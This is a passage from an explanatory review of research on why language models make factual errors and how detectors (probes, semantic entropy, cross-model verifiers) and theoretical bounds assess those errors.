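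Associations can mislead strong models even on questions that require no obscure facts. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone who lives 50 metres from a car wash and asks whether to walk or drive there. Many models recommend walking because they associate it with short distances, although the car has to be there to get washed. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

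Cases where researchers know which column of the table applies help show what detectors can do about associated errors.

### Planted associations when the answer is certainly missing

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, created such a case by inventing 20,000 people, each with a birth city, a university, an employer and three other attributes. Each attribute matched the one assigned to the person's surname with probability ρ, and was otherwise random. They then trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on half of these people. The models had no way to learn the other half's attributes, but they could guess them from the surnames.

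When ρ was 0, some detectors worked well. As ρ rose towards 0.9, all of them got much worse, including a linear probe on the hidden states and several measures based on output probabilities. The same happened when the researchers further trained an existing model, the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, on the invented people.

Strong associations also weakened refusal training. Wang and colleagues taught the models to reply "I don't know" about some people outside the training set and tested them on 5,000 others. The refusal rate fell as ρ rose. Accuracy on people the models had been trained on also fell, and both problems persisted as models grew from 100 million to 1 billion parameters. The unknown people had the same mix of names as the known ones, so the models could not identify them by unusual names.

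Part of this is unavoidable, because at ρ = 0.9 guessing from the surname gives the right attribute for at least 90% of unknown people. No detector that uses only the model could pick out the exceptions, as in the thought experiment about Brenda Johnston's birthplace. A detector could still identify people who were absent from the model's training data, but the lower refusal rates suggest that strong associations make even this harder. These results go beyond the experiment by Cheang and colleagues because the model here certainly has not stored the right answers.

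Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in larger models, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. As a stand-in for ρ, they measured how often the names in a question and in the model's usual answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. The more often they did, the worse every detector performed on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, and most were barely better than chance on the questions with the most overlap. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 also expressed more confidence and repeated their answers more often when the overlap was high. These results suggest that the problem isn't limited to small models, but they are weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because the researchers didn't control the associations and the groups of questions may differ in other ways.

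### Changing the question when the answer is stored

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai et al., 2026) studies the opposite case, in which the model can supply the relevant facts when asked about them separately. One prompt describes a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with a group called the All-Stars, and asks whether this is Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. The second fact rules out Clapton, but the model chooses him. The paper suggests that this is because the model links Clapton more strongly to the record label.

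They describe the choice as a competition between two associations, r leading to the right answer and w to the wrong one:

odds of right to wrong ∝ [π(r) / π(w)] × [P(question | r) / P(question | w)]

Here π is how common an association was in training, and the other ratio is how much better the question fits one association than the other. Suppose the link from Obama to Chicago is ten times as common as the link to Honolulu, and the word "born" fits Honolulu five times better. The odds of Honolulu against Chicago are then 5 to 10, so Chicago is the more likely answer. If "born" fitted Honolulu twenty times better, the same computation would give the right answer. The formula relies on simplifying assumptions, including that each association reliably leads to its own answer.

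Tong and colleagues tested whether a model relied on stronger associations for its wrong answers than for its right ones. Using Hu and colleagues' questions about pairs of scientists, they blanked out one descriptive phrase at a time and measured how much the model's preference between the two candidates shifted. The average shift was 0.453 for 454 wrong answers and 0.500 for 612 right ones. The model relied on strong associations in both cases, which supports the central point of Cheang and colleagues using a different method.

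In a separate experiment, three models were trained further on facts about invented people, with one of the facts appearing more or less often. The more often it appeared, the more the models' later answers shifted towards the person it described. This effect was about ten times as strong in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2.

The strength of an association doesn't reveal an error, but removing the association can. The detector that Tong and colleagues propose works in two steps:

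1. Find the phrase with the most influence on the choice between the two candidates.
2. Remove it, ask again and measure how the preference changes.

Removing the misleading phrase often leads the model to the right answer if its original answer was wrong. If the original answer was right, the model has usually lost its best evidence and becomes undecided. This method reached an AUROC of 0.910 on scientist questions where the model knew the relevant facts. The internal-state detectors that Hu and colleagues tried on such questions scored at most 0.73, although the two studies' set-ups may differ in other ways.

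The method requires additional runs of the model and, as tested, a choice between two named candidates. It also requires the model to have stored the right answer. If the model has only the wrong association, removing it leaves nothing to replace it, and the model will probably become undecided, which the detector treats as a sign of a right answer. Tong and colleagues therefore recommend checking against outside evidence when the model's knowledge is unreliable.

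## Wrong answers repeated every time, and what a second model can add

A second language model could provide outside evidence about whether an answer is wrong. This would be most useful when the first model shows no visible doubt, such as when it gives the same wrong answer every time it is asked. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these errors in *Too Consistent to Detect* and tested whether a second model's hidden states help to detect them.

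### Sixteen matching wrong answers

Tan and colleagues had each model answer each question once by taking the most likely token at each step (the greedy answer) and 15 more times by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Two answers counted as the same if a separate language model judged that each implied the other, so rewordings would match. An error was self-consistent if all 16 answers matched and were wrong. Any other wrong greedy answer was an inconsistent error.

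The sampling test counts the model as not knowing the right answer to such a question, because the model never gave that answer in 16 tries. This doesn't prove the answer is missing, since fifteen wrong samples are compatible with a success rate of up to 18%. Self-consistent errors therefore probably include both confident errors despite knowledge and the uninformed guesses described in *HACK*. Many may also be associated errors, since a strong association tends to bring up the same answer each time.

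Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors. These errors may not always be on the same questions, since a larger model could correct some of a smaller model's self-consistent errors and repeat a wrong answer on questions where the smaller model's answers varied. Tan and colleagues don't settle on a cause, but suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later fine-tuning. Reasoning may add to the problem, since *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that it makes errors more consistent.

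### How much detectors lose

To calculate semantic entropy, one of the detectors in the study, researchers group a model's sampled answers by meaning. In the simplest form, if p(c) is the share of samples in group c,

SE = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

If five of ten sampled answers are "Portland", three are "Leeds" and two are "London", the semantic entropy is about 1.49 bits. If all ten are "Portland", it is 0. A high value signals a likely error.

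The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and both datasets. Each comparison used equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The probe was a small three-layer network rather than a linear classifier. Its input was the hidden state at the last token of the answer, so it detected errors the model had already made.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
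|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

Semantic entropy fails almost entirely because of how self-consistent errors are defined. If every such error has an entropy of 0, no right answer can score lower, so the detector can at best tie them, for an AUROC of 0.5. It ranks any right answer that varies between samples as more likely to be wrong than the errors. If a share v of the right answers vary, the AUROC is (1 − v)/2, so 0.36 would mean that about 28% of them did. Two of the eight scores were slightly above 0.5, presumably because the detector drew its own ten samples.

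In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the difficulty remains without this circularity. They sampled three answers per question from each of four models. Two were diffusion models, which generate text by gradually filling in masked tokens. One of these, LLaDA, answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, though the reference answer is football.

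Disagreement among the answers detected repeated errors with AUROCs of only 0.34 to 0.55, compared with 0.80 to 0.96 for errors that varied. When the researchers instead measured variation in the wording or meaning of whole responses, the gap in AUROC shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. They also trained detectors only on the steps by which the diffusion models produced a single answer, and these detected repeated errors with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.79. Repeated errors therefore seem detectable, but harder to detect than varying ones even without comparing samples.

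As models improve, a growing share of their errors is self-consistent, which could make a detector less reliable. On SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on Llama's self-consistent errors and 0.88 on its inconsistent ones. The same detector's overall AUROC would be about 0.80 if 20% of the errors were self-consistent, but about 0.63 if 60% were.

### What is the probe still detecting?

When probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, their AUROC dropped by 0.06 to 0.14 on self-consistent errors but stayed well above chance. Variation between samples can't explain the remaining performance, because a probe that only reproduced semantic entropy would score about 0.5 or lower on these errors.

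The hidden states may contain a signal of uncertainty that is too weak to change any of the sampled answers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that repeated a wrong answer to a maths question while its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. This single example shows only that such cases can occur. The P(True) scores of up to 0.75 suggest that some of the signal also reaches the output when the model is prompted to judge its answer.

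The probe might instead detect an unfamiliar subject, a hard question or an implausible answer. Tan and colleagues did not include a text-only baseline, but their experiments with a second model provide some indirect evidence about this.

### The cross-model probe

The second model, called the verifier, processes the question together with the first model's answer. It doesn't write an answer of its own. A separate probe reads the verifier's hidden state, and the final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores,

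score = (1 − λ) × s(answering model) + λ × s(verifier)

where λ is the verifier's weight, chosen on validation data. For an invented example, suppose the first model repeats a wrong answer, and its own probe gives an error score of 0.30 while the verifier's probe gives 0.80. With λ = 0.85, the combined score is 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.725, which would probably trigger a warning. With λ = 0.25, it is only 0.425.

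Adding a verifier raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86 when the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when the datasets differed. The gains on inconsistent errors were about half as large. Qwen2.5 14B was the verifier for the other three models, and Llama 3.1 70B was the verifier for Qwen2.5 14B.

Tan and colleagues also compared verifiers of different sizes and families on the self-consistent errors that Qwen2.5 7B made on SciQ. Qwen2.5 7B's own probe scored 0.825.

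| Verifier | Weight λ | Verifier's probe alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

A verifier from the other family improved the combined score by about 0.01, while a much larger verifier improved it by about 0.03. With Qwen2.5 72B as the verifier, the best weight on its score was 1, so the answering model's own hidden states added nothing.

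The 3-billion-parameter verifiers did almost as well on their own as the answering model's probe. Most of the signal is therefore available to any model that reads the same text, which suggests that the probes largely detect hard questions or implausible answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found something similar for invented names, dates and citations in long answers. When a detector trained on one model's hidden states was tested on other models' text, its score was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on its own model's text. Detectors built on larger models did better.

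### Does the verifier have the missing fact?

A larger verifier may do better because it has stored the right answer, and the wrong one conflicts with it. The missing information would then be in the second model's parameters, where no probe on the first model could recover it. This can't explain every gain, because the small verifiers also help, and they probably store fewer facts than the answering model. Averaging two imperfect probes can improve a score by itself. Combining two probes on the same model would show how much of the gain comes from averaging.

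Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, provide better evidence that stored facts matter. Their method needs no trained probe. It measures how improbable a second model finds the first model's answer, using

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token))

where p(token) is the probability that the second model gives to each of the answer's T tokens. In their example, Llama gives 1942 as the year the United States entered World War II, and Qwen assigns that token a low probability.

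On TriviaQA, this score had an AUROC of 0.78 when the second model was much more accurate than the first, but only 0.59 when the two were close. Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B differed in accuracy by one percentage point, and when Qwen checked Mistral, the AUROC was 0.42, compared with 0.85 for the uncertainty in Mistral's own token probabilities. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, a more accurate second model gave no clear advantage. For open questions about facts, a second model seems to help mainly when it has stored facts that the first one lacks.

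In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) compared only the text of sampled answers. They measured how much a model's answers differed from those of other models, then subtracted how much the model's own answers differed from one another. When a model repeats the same wrong answer, its own answers barely differ, so any warning comes from disagreement with the other models. In tests on five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, this measure separated wrong from right answers best on questions where the model's own answers varied least.

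### When the second model makes the same mistake

Tan and colleagues based their method on the observation that different models rarely share self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. On the other 90.4%, Llama may have answered correctly, varied its answers, or repeated a different wrong answer. Llama was also five times as large as Qwen, so two models of similar size might share more of these errors.

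Darshan and colleagues also found that repetition depends on the model. LLaDA and the other diffusion model, Dream, both failed on the same 347 questions. Dream repeated an answer on 67 of the 248 questions where LLaDA did (27%), and on 17 of the other 99 (17%).

Shared errors look much more common on multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Models from the same developer agreed more often. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on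 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

These figures are compatible with the 9.6% because they cover only questions that both models got wrong, and models are more likely to agree on a wrong answer when there are few options. Some apparent errors may also be faults in the test. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found science questions on which repeated runs of different models agreed on the same wrong option, but a minority of these questions seemed ambiguous or mislabelled.

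For open questions, a second model is most likely to share an error when both models learned the same misconception or association from similar text. If neither has stored the fact, the second model may still guess differently, but it can't supply the right answer. This case is probably common, because different models lack many of the same obscure facts.

Choosing a model from a different family may help less than one would expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, then the share they both accept is

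p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.3. Both models then accept the same 8.8% of false claims. Replacing the second model with a less similar one, so that ρ falls to 0.2, lowers this share to 7.2%. If the replacement instead accepts only 10% of false claims and ρ stays at 0.3, the share falls to 5.6%.

The results for 15 models of 1.7 to 405 billion parameters fit this pattern. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose slightly. The researchers also trained detectors to find these shared errors, and a detector using only the better model's hidden states did as well as one using both models' states. The models judged prepared claims rather than each other's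 answers, but the finding suggests that the cross-model probe gains more from a better-informed verifier than from a different one.

### Using a larger model to identify missing knowledge

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues had earlier used a larger model to find out why a smaller one was uncertain (*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, 2024). A model may be unsure how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in" because it hasn't stored the answer, Sweden. It may be equally unsure how to continue "Vänern is" because many continuations are acceptable. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric.

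The researchers selected tokens in ordinary text for which a small model's next-token probabilities had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits. They labelled the small model's uncertainty as epistemic if a larger model was nearly certain at the same point, and as aleatoric if the larger model was about as uncertain as the small one. They then trained linear probes to predict the label from the small model's hidden states, so they needed the larger model only for labelling.

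For LLaMA 7B, with labels from the 30- or 65-billion-parameter version, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.94 on new Wikipedia articles, compared with 0.54 for the small model's entropy alone. Without further training, the probes scored 0.79 to 0.82 on computer code, so they had learned more than patterns specific to Wikipedia. The test left out tokens on which the larger model was only moderately certain, and including them lowered accuracy from about 85% to 75%.

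They also tried a method without labels, which put a possible continuation into the prompt and checked whether the model then copied it. They expected more copying when the model lacked a fact. The method scored 0.68 to 0.71 for LLaMA 7B but only 0.53 to 0.54 for Pythia models, where it did no better than the entropy baseline.

The small model's hidden states thus contain information about whether a better-informed model would be certain, though not necessarily about what it would answer. But Ahdritz and colleagues tested tokens on which the small model was visibly uncertain, so the results don't carry over directly to self-consistent errors. The method also wrongly labels a question as having no single answer when the larger model is uncertain because it lacks the fact too.

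*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024), a later paper from the same line of work, gives conditions under which a predictor can separate the two kinds of uncertainty without treating another model as the truth. The predictor has to spread weight over possible probabilities instead of outputting a single one. For a fair coin, it would put all the weight on a 50% chance of heads. For a coin that has either two heads or two tails, it would put half the weight on 0% and half on 100%. Both average to 50%, but more knowledge would remove the uncertainty only in the second case. If the predictor meets the paper's calibration condition, its estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty, the part that more knowledge would not remove, is correct on average over all inputs that receive the same prediction, though not necessarily for any single question.

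## Two mathematical results on errors about facts never learned

The experiments described so far tested particular models and detectors. Two theorems from 2025 are much more general. The first applies to any language model that learns from a finite amount of text, and the second applies to any detector that learns from examples. Neither theorem refers to hidden states, so applying them to activations requires further reasoning.

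### From judging statements to producing them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, link a model's errors to how well it could sort valid statements from false ones. They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, with |V| and |E| members. Any model can then serve as a classifier, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Half of the test for this classifier consists of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half consists of errors drawn at random. The theorem is

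error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the classifier) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training distribution.

The proof treats accepted and rejected statements separately. Each accepted error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model outputs it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds more than twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements together about as much probability as they have in the training distribution. At most |V|/|E| of that probability goes to valid statements, because the model gives each one at most 1/|E|, and the rest goes to errors.

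Suppose a model has never come across Brenda Johnston's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. With 364 wrong dates, the threshold is 1/364, and each date's probability of 1/365 falls just below it. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so the classifier's error rate is 1/2. Since δ is 0 here, the model must be wrong at least 1 − 1/364 of the time, or about 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

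### Facts that appear once

Birthdays are an example of what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts. Each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a fixed set and independently of the answers to all other questions. The training data consist of N examples, each pairing a question with either its right answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions whose right answer appears exactly once in the data, divided by N.

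The singleton rate estimates how much the data leave out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthday mentions in a large sample of text are of birthdays that appear only once, then about a fifth of the birthday mentions in new text from the same source will be of birthdays missing from the sample. The theorem's errors come from these missing birthdays, not from the ones that appeared once.

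With a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model for which

error rate ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The theorem also describes a calibrated model that, again with a probability of at least 99%, achieves

error rate ≤ sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N

The table applies both formulas to birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0.

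| Training examples (N) | Any calibrated model errs at least | Some calibrated model errs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | No guarantee | 32.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100,000,000 | 18.0% | 20.1% |

Kalai and colleagues say that if 20% of birthdays appear once, one should expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays. This summary omits the correction terms, which are still large at a million examples.

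*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a version of the paper published in *Nature*, discusses where the bound applies. Texts mention most capital cities many times, so the bound does not imply that models will make errors about them, and models rarely do. A birthday in an obituary may appear only once. References to books and articles usually appear several times, yet models are notorious for inventing them. The researchers suggest that the network may store such references poorly, so facts missing from the data are not the only source of invented answers.

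A system can avoid errors without contradicting the theorem. For example, a database can answer the questions it contains and return "I don't know" to all others, though it is then badly calibrated as measured by δ. Such a system has to recognise which questions it can't answer, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

### What the theorem implies about hidden states

The proof depends on the observation that answers missing from the training data can't influence training. One can therefore imagine drawing those answers after training has finished. This is a rigorous form of the thought experiment about two worlds, one in which Brenda Johnston was born in Portland and one in which she was born in Leeds.

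The same argument covers hidden states, because a model computes them from its trained weights and the prompt. If someone picks Johnston's birthday at random after the model has computed these states, each of the 365 dates is equally likely to be right, whatever the states contain. On such questions, a probe cannot separate lucky guesses from wrong ones better than chance. A larger model or labels for other people's birthdays would not help.

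A model's internal states can still differ according to whether a birthday was in the training data, because its presence can change the weights. The calibrated model in the second half of the theorem gives the right date whenever it answers a question covered by its data, and otherwise spreads its answers evenly over all 365 dates. The entropy of its answers is 0 bits in the first case and 8.5 bits in the second. A language model computes these probabilities from its last hidden state, so a model that behaved this way would need different hidden states for the two cases. A detector that used this difference could flag every guess as wrong and be mistaken about only one in 365.

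Pretraining gives a model some reason to develop such a difference. When a birthday first comes up in the text, the model has to predict it without having seen it, and a confident wrong prediction costs more than an even spread. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's own birthday, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. (The right date is in autumn.)

But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a real model spreads its guesses across many answers. A model that spread its guesses would almost never repeat the same wrong date sixteen times, so the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues counted must involve either poor calibration or facts that aren't arbitrary. Models are often well calibrated when pretraining ends, but later training can worsen their calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated, because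 it should abstain instead of guessing.

Many real facts aren't arbitrary either. A name may hint at a birthplace, as the surnames did in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Some guesses are then more likely to be right than others, and a probe could beat chance by detecting how strong the hint is. The theorem also assumes error-free training data, one way to write each fact, and users who ask the same mix of questions as appears in the training text. *Nature*'s version notes that the error rate may rise if the last assumption fails. *Innovation* (2026), which extends an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, points out that "fact" in that framework means only a statement that the source documents could contain, with no separate notion of truth.

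### When memory is too small to recognise what is missing

The ideal model in the theorem has a perfect record of which birthdays it has learned. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) studies what happens when memory is limited. It considers a huge set of plausible claims, of which a small random subset are facts. The model stores a limited amount of information about this subset and then gives each claim a confidence score. All claims outside the subset count as false, so there are no true claims that the model has not seen and would have to guess.

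If training penalises errors with the usual logarithmic loss, the most memory-efficient solution gives every fact the same high score. Most false claims get a score of zero, but a share q of them get exactly the same score as the facts, where

q = 2^(−b)

and b is the number of bits stored per fact. With 5 bits, about 3% of false claims look like facts, and with 10 bits about 0.1% do. No cut-off on the score can separate these claims from the facts.

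A probe on hidden states can use more information than a single score. However, a second bound applies to any yes-or-no decision based on the model's memory, including the probe's, unless the probe's training adds information about the facts being tested. Accepting 90% of the facts and only 1% of the false claims requires at least 5.5 bits of memory per fact. The memory needed to accept no false claims at all grows without limit as the set of possible claims grows.

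The formula can also be applied to people instead of claims, to calculate how much memory a model needs to recognise when it hasn't learned someone's birthday. Suppose a model must recognise everyone whose birthday it has learned and wrongly recognise at most 1% of everyone else. If names give no clue to which group a person is in, this takes at least 6.6 bits per learned birthday, not much less than the 8.5 bits needed to store the date itself. Real models can save memory by relying on clues such as fame, but they then make mistakes about famous people whose birthdays they haven't learned.

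Guo and Li tested the theory by training small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters, and some strings outside the set scored as high as those inside it. They also fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 random ID numbers or real book numbers, and it used only 14 to 22% more information than the theoretical minimum for its error rates. Both experiments trained models to judge strings, not to answer questions. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) builds on this work by proving that, if the information per fact stays bounded, a model that keeps recalling a fixed share of the facts can't bring its rate of false acceptances to zero, however sparse the facts become.

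### Detecting errors from true statements alone

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, turn from the model to the detector. They describe detection as a game:

1. An adversary chooses the true world K from a known, possibly infinite list of worlds, each of which is a set of true statements. It also chooses G, the set of all statements that the model outputs.
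2. At each step, the detector receives a statement that is true in K. Every true statement turns up eventually, and statements may repeat.
3. The detector asks whether the model outputs certain statements, as many as it likes so long as the number is finite. It then guesses whether G contains anything false.

The detector succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some step onwards. It has unlimited computing power and can look up which statements are true in each listed world, but it doesn't know which world is the true one.

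An invented example shows how a detector can fail. A model outputs every statement in an endless list. In one possible world, all the statements are true. In each of the others, only the first n are true, with a different n for each world. The adversary repeats the first statement until the detector reports errors, which it eventually must because all the other statements could be false. The adversary then reveals the second statement and repeats the first two until the detector reports errors again, and so on. Every statement eventually appears, so all of them are true, but the detector never permanently stops reporting errors.

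Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible exactly when a learner could identify the true world from the same statements. If the learner can identify the true world, a detector can do the same and check the model's statements against it one by one. Conversely, if detection is possible, the learner can run the detector on each candidate world as if that world were the model's output. The detector eventually rejects candidates that contain something false, and the statements received so far rule out candidates that lack something true. Eventually, the first candidate on the list to pass both tests is the true world.

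In 1980, the mathematician Dana Angluin worked out the condition under which such identification is possible. Each world must have a finite set of true statements that rules out every smaller world contained in it. The world in which the whole list is true has no such set, because any finite part of the list is also true in some smaller world. Few collections of worlds meet the condition. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) notes that even the regular languages, a simple class of sets of strings, do not.

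This negative result doesn't apply directly to detectors that read hidden states or compare repeated samples. The detector in the game receives only information about whether the model outputs a statement, not how probable the statement was or what the model computed to produce it. Such information can help, as in a result by Papazov and Flammarion that *Flood and Harvest* (2026) describes, where information about the computation makes it possible to learn computable functions when inputs and outputs alone are not enough. This is only an analogy, since nobody has proved a similar result for hidden states and missing facts.

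### What labelled errors add

In a second version of the game, the detector receives every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. Detection is then possible for every countable collection of worlds. The detector reports errors as soon as it has received the label "false" for any statement the model outputs. If the model outputs a falsehood, the detector will eventually receive its label.

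Karbasi and colleagues take this as support for training detectors on labelled errors, and cite an earlier hidden-state classifier as an example. But the method in the proof only looks up statements that have already been labelled. It can reject "Portland" as Brenda Johnston's birthplace only after someone has labelled that exact statement, whereas a probe has to score answers nobody has labelled.

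A probe's labels add information from outside the model about which past answers were wrong. If ignorance leaves a common trace in the model's internal states, the probe can learn to recognise it on new questions. When the facts are arbitrary, though, the labels contain no information about the right answers to those questions.

Probes need few labels, which fits this account. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a usable direction with about 160 labelled questions. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports two detectors that came close to their best performance with 250 labelled examples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Those 250 right-or-wrong labels contain at most 250 bits, enough to specify only 29 birthdays. The probes must therefore have learned a fairly general pattern, which could be either ignorance or question difficulty.

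The positive theorem also requires perfect labels. If the list wrongly marks one true statement as false and the model outputs it, the detector will report errors forever, even if the model never makes one. Real labels are often noisy. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), for example, trained probes on labels from a simple rule and a judge model, and acknowledged mistakes in both. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that noisy training labels made supervised detectors worse, especially fine-tuned ones.

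In the game, the detector also gives a single verdict on the whole model. Any real language model outputs at least one falsehood, so a detector could win by always reporting errors, but this would not help someone who wants to know whether "Portland" is right. Karbasi and colleagues suggest testing instead whether the share of false statements exceeds some limit. They leave that problem open, along with how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether detection is still possible when some labels are wrong.
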